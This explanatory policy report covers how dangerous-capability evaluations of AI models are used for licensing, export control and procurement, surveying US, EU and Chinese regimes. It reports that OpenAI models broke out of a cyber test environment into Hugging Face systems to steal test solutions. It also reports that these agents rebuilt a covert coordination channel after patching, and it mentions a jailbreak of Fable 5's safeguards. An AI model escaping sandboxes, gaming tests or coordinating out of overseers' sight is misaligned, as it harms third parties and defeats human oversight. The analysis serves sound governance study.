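# Using dangerous-capability evaluations for licensing, export control and procurement

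## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and what they were built for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and some concern harm that a model might do on its own. Evaluators usually run them as a suite, which is a fixed set of tests with a procedure for running and scoring them. AI companies and government institutes developed the suites to find out when a new model needs stronger safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, to keep it from giving harmful help. Governments now also use the results, or propose to use them, to decide whether a company may release a model, who abroad may use it and whether a public agency may buy it. This is repurposing, which means using a suite's results for a decision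 that its designers did not have in mind. How well repurposing can work depends a good deal on the suite's contents.

### Inside a suite

An evaluation suite rests on a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and what currently stops them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's existing expertise, money, materials and equipment, and an AI model may add rungs to it. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds very little for someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but possibly quite a lot for a state with a civilian nuclear industry. "Can it help make a weapon?" is therefore too vague a question to test,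 and the threat model has to name the actor, the harm and the bottleneck that the AI might remove.

The tasks are proxies for that bottleneck. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates closed-ended tasks, where the model picks from a list of answers, from open-ended ones, where it has to produce something new. A multiple-choice test on virology is cheap to run and quick to score, but it measures knowledge, and a model with that knowledge may still be unable to do the work. A task that requires the model to plan, use tools and correct its own mistakes over many steps is closer to the threat but much more expensive to build.

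Strictly, an evaluation score applies to a model in a particular set-up. Carro and colleagues list the details that identify the tested system, including the version, any fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), the settings, the tools and the inference budget, which caps how much text or how many queries the model may use. A model with a command line and a large budget can do things that the same model cannot do in one chat reply.

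Elicitation is the effort that evaluators spend on getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, better tools, more computing time or further training. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. For example, a model that refuses to write attack code scores zero even if it could have written it. This is why developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, a practice described in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is NIST's AI testing centre. The resulting score describes what the model can do with those safeguards reduced or removed. A separate test is needed to find out whether a member of the public could get the same help from the released product, for example with a jailbreak (a way of prompting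 a model that gets past its safeguards).

Evaluators then score the model's work. A program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden file, or an expert can mark a laboratory protocol against a list of criteria. A second AI model can also do the marking, though Carro and colleagues advise against using one from the same family as the model being tested, because such graders tend to rate their own family's output too highly. Scoring only the end result can miss serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps, can book the right flight and still have made a huge mistake on the way, which nobody will see without reading the whole sequence of steps.

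Cheating can make a score nearly useless as a measure of how well a model performs the tasks in an evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where, according to CSIS, they obtained test solutions. The break-in clearly demonstrated cyber capability, but the scoring procedure had no way to record it.

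Scores also need a baseline. One option is to compare the model with experts attempting the same tasks. According to a 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cited by CSIS, frontier models, the most advanced of their time, had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Another option is to compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they had before. This is much closer to the threat model, because an actor without the model can still use a search engine and a textbook.

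Finally, someone has to write a conclusion about what the results show, such as whether the model gives a novice material help towards a biological weapon. No formula derives that conclusion from the scores. CSIS wants the written result to state which human interventions and physical obstacles remain and where the test fell short of real conditions.

### Four kinds of result

People who talk about a model's "evaluation results" may mean any of four rather different things.

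A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right, or an average over several such sets. For example, CAISI's comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models combined nine public benchmarks and one internal test, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The tests covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, most of which are general abilities not tied to a threat model.

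Even a benchmark that targets the right capability covers only its own questions. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is estimated performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ widely. If a model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy on that run is 60%. If the 20 questions are a random draw from a large pool, a standard 95% interval for its accuracy on the pool runs from about 39% to 78%, so the result is not a safe basis for a rule that changes a decision at 50%. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which introduced a draft guide, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

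A completed simulated attack is more direct evidence. Evaluators build a target, such as the simulated company networks that UK AISI uses as cyber ranges, and test whether the model can complete the attack. Success shows that the model can carry out the whole attack under those conditions, with those tools and that budget. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better elicitation might have changed the result. Test conditions also never exactly match real ones. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

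Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, and the uplift is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it. Researchers sometimes report a ratio of odds instead, which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the group with the model, not 47%.

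That study measured writing. In a separate trial, 153 participants did laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage task. The two findings are compatible because a good protocol removes one obstacle but doesn't provide manual skill or prevent repeated failure at the bench. A trial of that size also can't rule out a modest effect. The trial used models from mid-2025, so by the following summer its results described systems about a year out of date. This is a standing weakness of a method that needs volunteers, laboratories and months to carry out. Official guidance is still a draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment from November 24, 2026 until February 22.

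Some definitions of capability evaluation exclude studies like these. Carro and colleagues, for example, leave out evaluations that measure real-world effects, typically with human subjects and with the AI's assistance as the intervention. This exclusion is awkward for a government interested in harm, because much of the best evidence may come from the excluded evaluations.

In biology, a single test rarely settles whether a capability is dangerous, so the assessment usually depends on expert judgement. CSIS gives a case from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. CSIS takes a narrow view of this result. Because the work took expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and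 extensive laboratory screening, CSIS sees little help for a novice, but perhaps real help for a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider. That seems right, but it is a judgement about who could use the models and what would stand in their way, and another specialist could weigh the same evidence differently.

### The decision the tests were meant to inform

These evaluations were originally built for AI developers. Several companies have published safety frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The details differ, and the companies revise them, but the frameworks work in broadly the same way. The company describes in advance a level of capability that would worry it, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for signs of it. If a model's test results reach the threshold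 for action, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or delays the release.

A test for this purpose does not need to provide strong proof. If it wrongly flags a model that is not dangerous, the company loses some revenue and customers wait some weeks for a product they had no claim to. If it misses a dangerous model, many other people could suffer far greater harm. So it makes sense for a developer to act on suspicion, and some have applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, without firm evidence that a model had crossed the line. The restriction binds only the company, which owes nobody a hearing and can lift it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

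The same freedom lets a company do too little. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face affair cited by CSIS, OpenAI's models had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. Nothing outside the company required it to treat the earlier coordination as a warning.

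### Who runs the evaluations

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They have the earliest and fullest access to their models, and an obvious interest in the results. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, mainly tests how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Outside evaluators like METR depend on the developers' cooperation. The Associated Press notes that the big developers can limit independent firms' access and do without their evaluations. UK AISI tests models for the British government, covering cyber, biological, chemical and other risks.

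The American counterpart, which has changed its name twice, began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

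In November 2024 the institute set up an interagency task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring in expertise that a standards agency lacks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the first members, which came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. The members develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

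Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes those partnerships as older deals with the same three companies, while MeriTalk describes them as the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's account fits the record better, because Anthropic and OpenAI were the two partners NIST announced in 2024.

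The stated aims changed over those 20 months. In 2024, NIST described the aims as safety research and feedback to developers. The 2026 announcement still includes voluntary product improvements, and adds the aim of giving government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". Neither announcement mentions any power to stop a release.

The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov. It was in official use by October 16, 2026, when the centre co-published guidance on AI incidents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The centre's mandate is still voluntary. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing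 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (2026), the centre leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign systems.

The centre's position is insecure, though. In June 2026 *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, cited unnamed sources who said administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. The Associated Press found in November that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Publication has not stopped entirely, as NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June.

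### What changes when a government decides

A test result that leads a developer to restrict its own conduct can also lead a government to restrict someone else's. Who is restricted depends on whether the government uses the result for licensing, export control or procurement.

Licensing makes it unlawful to take a step such as releasing a model without official permission. It binds the developer and, through the developer, everyone who would have used the model. The voluntary agreements are not licensing. The executive order of June 2, 2026 singles out models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, and whether it comes close to licensing depends on its detailed terms.

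Export controls ban or require a permit for the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, organisations or people. They bind the exporter, which in this case is the developer or a company that hosts the model, and cut off access for foreign users who had no part in the decision.

A government procurement decision binds the purchasing agency and the vendors that want to sell to it, but private customers can still use the model. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage.

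## Deciding whether a model may be released

In a licensing system, the government can use an evaluation to choose which models to review and to decide whether a reviewed model passes. A fairly rough test is good enough for choosing which models to review, because a false alarm only subjects the developer to some weeks of extra scrutiny. Deciding whether a model passes requires a much more accurate test, because a false alarm keeps a harmless product off the market and a miss gives a dangerous one official approval.

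Governments have so far used capability tests, or simpler stand-ins such as the amount of computing used in training, mainly for the first job, and have left the second to judgement. China is the exception because it sets numerical pass marks, but its tests assess the content of a model's answers and barely cover dangerous capabilities.

| Regime | Who submits | Subject of the tests | Who sets the threshold | What follows |
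|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, in force) | Developers that choose to take part | Advanced cyber capabilities | The director of the National Security Agency, in secret | Early access for the government, with no pass mark |
| AI Act (EU, in force) | Developers above a training-compute line | Large-scale ("systemic") risks | EU legislators; the Commission can adjust the line | Legal duties; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
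| American AI Security Act (US, bill) | Developers of covered models | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | The Commerce Department, by regulation | Release generally depends on carrying out the agency's recommendations |
| Filing rules (China, in force) | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Content of answers | The national standards committee | Public launch after a successful filing |

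### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House scrapped it in May. Section 3 of the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

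The first is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It does not cover biological or chemical capabilities. The order assigns the determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Read literally, the sentence assigning the determination only covers who sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model is above the threshold. That is probably how it works in practice, since the order names nobody else to make that decision.

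The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The text allows for government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners, though a developer could offer only a week. News reports usually describe the period as up to 30 days before release, but the public launch may come after the release to partners.

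Section 3 sets no pass mark, does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days, and does not require the developer to wait for an answer. The benchmark therefore serves only the first of the two purposes. Designated models can also be useful for defence. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, because a model that is good at finding security flaws in software is also useful to the people who have to patch them.

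Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to impose such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

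Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House has kept the text private, so the public account comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 4, 2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. This fits oddly with the order, which calls for a threshold on a benchmark. The classified threshold may well define the term more precisely, but developers without access to it have to guess what it is.

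The framework also leaves out open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports an explicit statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. An open model can therefore get lighter treatment than a closed model with the same cyber score, even though nobody can recall the open model once it is released.

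In September, companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models counted. One source told Axios that the definition of those models amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, September 9, 2026).

### The release of GPT-5.6

The first real case predated the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to give its next model only to a small set of government-approved partners. No American administration had previously asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day.

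Based on its own tests, OpenAI placed the model below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. Its statement mentions no government test result and no score that the model had to reach before a wider launch.

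Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. A clearance requirement would mean that OpenAI needed the government's permission, while sharing the list may only have notified the government.

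OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI said it then received a green light from government leadership. It released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

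The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this was licensing in practice. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now determines the standards for new models, the early users and the date of public release, and that the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to everyone else. Similarly, a person familiar with the framework discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm Ropes & Gray had made a milder prediction when the order came out, saying that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards that companies cannot easily ignore.

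Whether the case of GPT-5.6 counts as licensing depends on which part of licensing is meant. A licence involves permission, and this case seems to have involved it too. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and changed its plans at the government's request. The company then waited for approval.

A licensing system also needs a penalty for going ahead without permission, and there is less evidence that one exists. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that the government acted against Fable 5 after another company discovered a jailbreak and alerted officials. The episode showed that the government could take a model away from its users, but not that a developer would be penalised for declining a pre-release review. The Center for American Progress gives no example of a developer that was.

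Finally, OpenAI had no published standard to meet, so it could not know in advance which result would be good enough. In this respect it was worse off than a licence applicant, who can normally find out the requirements. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but it is a stretch to apply the term to the whole framework.

OpenAI objected to the process becoming the long-term default, and said it had agreed to it because this seemed the best way to get a broad release within weeks.

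### The EU AI Act

European law requires developers of the most capable models to take part in oversight, but they do not need permission to release a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, and the Commission decides.

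The compute threshold does the first job without any capability test. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and poor prompting cannot change it. But compute is an indirect measure of capability, and a small model that specialises in hacking could fall below the threshold. The Commission can therefore also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size and training data, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

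The developer of a designated model has to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. The developer does not need the Commission to approve the results before releasing the model.

Article 92 allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a model itself if the developer has supplied too little information to judge its compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Under Article 93, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

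These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no maximum capability score for models. The Commission has to justify an intervention with evidence about the particular model, usually when people are already using it. This avoids delaying every new release because a few are dangerous, but a recall does little once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers.

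### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill would be much closer to a licence than anything in Executive Order 14409. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to these models before first releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

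The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. MeriTalk mentions no score that a model has to reach, so the agency would apparently turn its findings into recommendations case by case.

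If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model. This protects companies from an endless review, but the outcome can then depend on how busy the agency is. A model might go to market because the NSA found nothing wrong, or because it ran out of time. Customers should not treat a release after a missed deadline as evidence that the model passed.

The deadline also limits the kinds of evidence the NSA could collect. Sixty days is enough for benchmarks and simulated attacks but not for a laboratory trial with volunteers, so reviewers assessing biological weapons risks would mostly depend on whatever trials the developer had already run.

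### China's pass marks

China adopted numerical pass marks before the United States had a pre-release framework. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The provider tests the service itself or hires someone else to, then sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which can run its own checks. Although the process is formally a filing, in practice a provider waits for the filing to be accepted before launching.

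The pass marks come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. It sets three requirements for a service's answers:

- The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

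A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same ground since November 1, 2025. The figures above are those of the 2024 document.

The third requirement prevents a provider from passing the second by making the model refuse almost everything. Some of the questions that a service has to answer concern sensitive subjects, such as China's political system and history, so the model can't avoid politics altogether. Together, the two refusal tests limit both how often a model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer, which the American framework has not done publicly.

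China's tests cover 31 content risks, such as material that threatens state security, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass comfortably and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. A pass mark works for these tests partly because the rule concerns the answers themselves. A reviewer can mark each answer as acceptable or not, and with 1,000 answers the sampling error around a 90% result is only about two percentage points. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, evaluators must also infer the likelihood of real harm from success on a proxy task, and a larger sample of questions does not justify that inference. China's experience therefore shows that a state can apply pass marks across a whole industry, but it offers little help in choosing one for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

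### Should review be mandatory?

The main argument for mandatory review is that a voluntary system depends on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to check. Sexton points out that AI companies can withdraw at any time, which Americans would not accept from the makers of cars, medicines or nuclear technology. He wants each frontier model reviewed for whether it is safe to release, with the power to block any that fails. He also thinks a statute would be better for developers than the present arrangement, because the White House already has the final say and uses it unpredictably.

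Gottheimer argued in November that outside organisations can help developers with testing but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. This is fairly persuasive for cyber capabilities, where the most realistic test may involve classified knowledge of how foreign states attack networks. It has less bearing on whether the government should also have the power to block a release.

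The most serious objection is that mandatory review would give the president too much power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to the best models before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving a rival's. Sexton, who favours mandatory review, accepts the risk that a future administration could use release decisions for purposes other than safety.

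Supporters of a statute reply that officials already exercise this power informally, and that a statute could limit it. Even the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the limits. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA both examine a model and make the recommendations on which its release depends. The Act would be stronger if it separated these roles.

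The Federation of American Scientists proposes one way to separate them. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409, while government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

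Private auditors are another option. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, provides for independent verification organisations, which would audit developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that developers would pay their own auditors and that nobody would have to decide before a launch whether the model should go ahead.

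Critics also doubt that the government has enough testers. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is above the Associated Press's later figure but in his view still too little to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would authorise that amount for each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and new staff take time to hire and clear. A mandatory system that started before the testers were in place would either delay every model or, with a deadline like Gottheimer's, let many through without proper testing.

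The last big objection is delay. Developers release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. Delay also harms security by keeping good tools from the people who defend computer systems, as OpenAI complained during the GPT-5.6 preview. Gottheimer's reply, quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, is that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". The 30-day clock lends some support to that claim, and giving trusted defenders the model first, as both Sexton and the executive order envisage, would prevent much of the harm to security. Still, 60 days would be more than four times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted, and the requirement would apply again to every substantial modification. The amount of delay would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department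 defines "substantial".

None of these American proposals is law. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November 18, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes the roundup lists cover state laws, incident reporting and AI systems that help to build their successors, and none would add a decision before release.

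The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. All three bills lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses, under a president who has so far insisted on a voluntary system.

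## Restricting access by foreign users and countries

An export control restricts a transfer because of who would receive it. Officials considering one have to judge what foreign users would gain from a model and whether those users could get an equivalent elsewhere, whereas for a general release they have to judge whether the model is safe enough for the public. If a Chinese company offers an equally capable model for anyone to download, blocking the American one takes customers from its developer and denies foreign users very little.

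Under US export regulations, an item has foreign availability if buyers can get something of comparable quality from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can't show by itself that a control would work, because a model outside the control's reach may score just as well.

### What a control can attach to

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. AI models do not fit neatly into these regulations. BIS could try to control a model's weights, remote access to it, or the technical knowledge in its answers.

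A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with the architecture they make up the whole working model. Once they are sent abroad, the recipient can copy them, run them unsupervised and remove the safeguards, and nobody can take them back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, which export regulations can cover.

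Remote access is much harder to treat as an export, because the user receives a model's answers but never its weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The bill had not become law by November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

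The best argument for treating access to a model as an export is that it allows distillation. A foreign laboratory can send the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, gaining some of the original's abilities without obtaining its weights. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough to make access an export. Giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though an engineer with enough time can work back from it to the source code.

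A control on technical knowledge would apply to the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to produce a controlled toxin might qualify. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised this possibility. This type of control would most closely match what dangerous-capability evaluations measure, but officials would have to identify which controlled items the model's answers help with.

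The focus on knowledge also explains why access by a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. A person can learn something in California and take it home without shipping anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which is legally an export to Canada. The rule can apply to many of an AI company's own researchers.

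### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The cyber risk from Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block an answer when a request looks dangerous.

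On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's response for the controls, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused to fix anything.

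Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that certain transfers now need a licence. Such letters are fairly common in the semiconductor trade and usually concern particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

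The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including American users.

The letter's legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on items at risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds that the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its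 authority.

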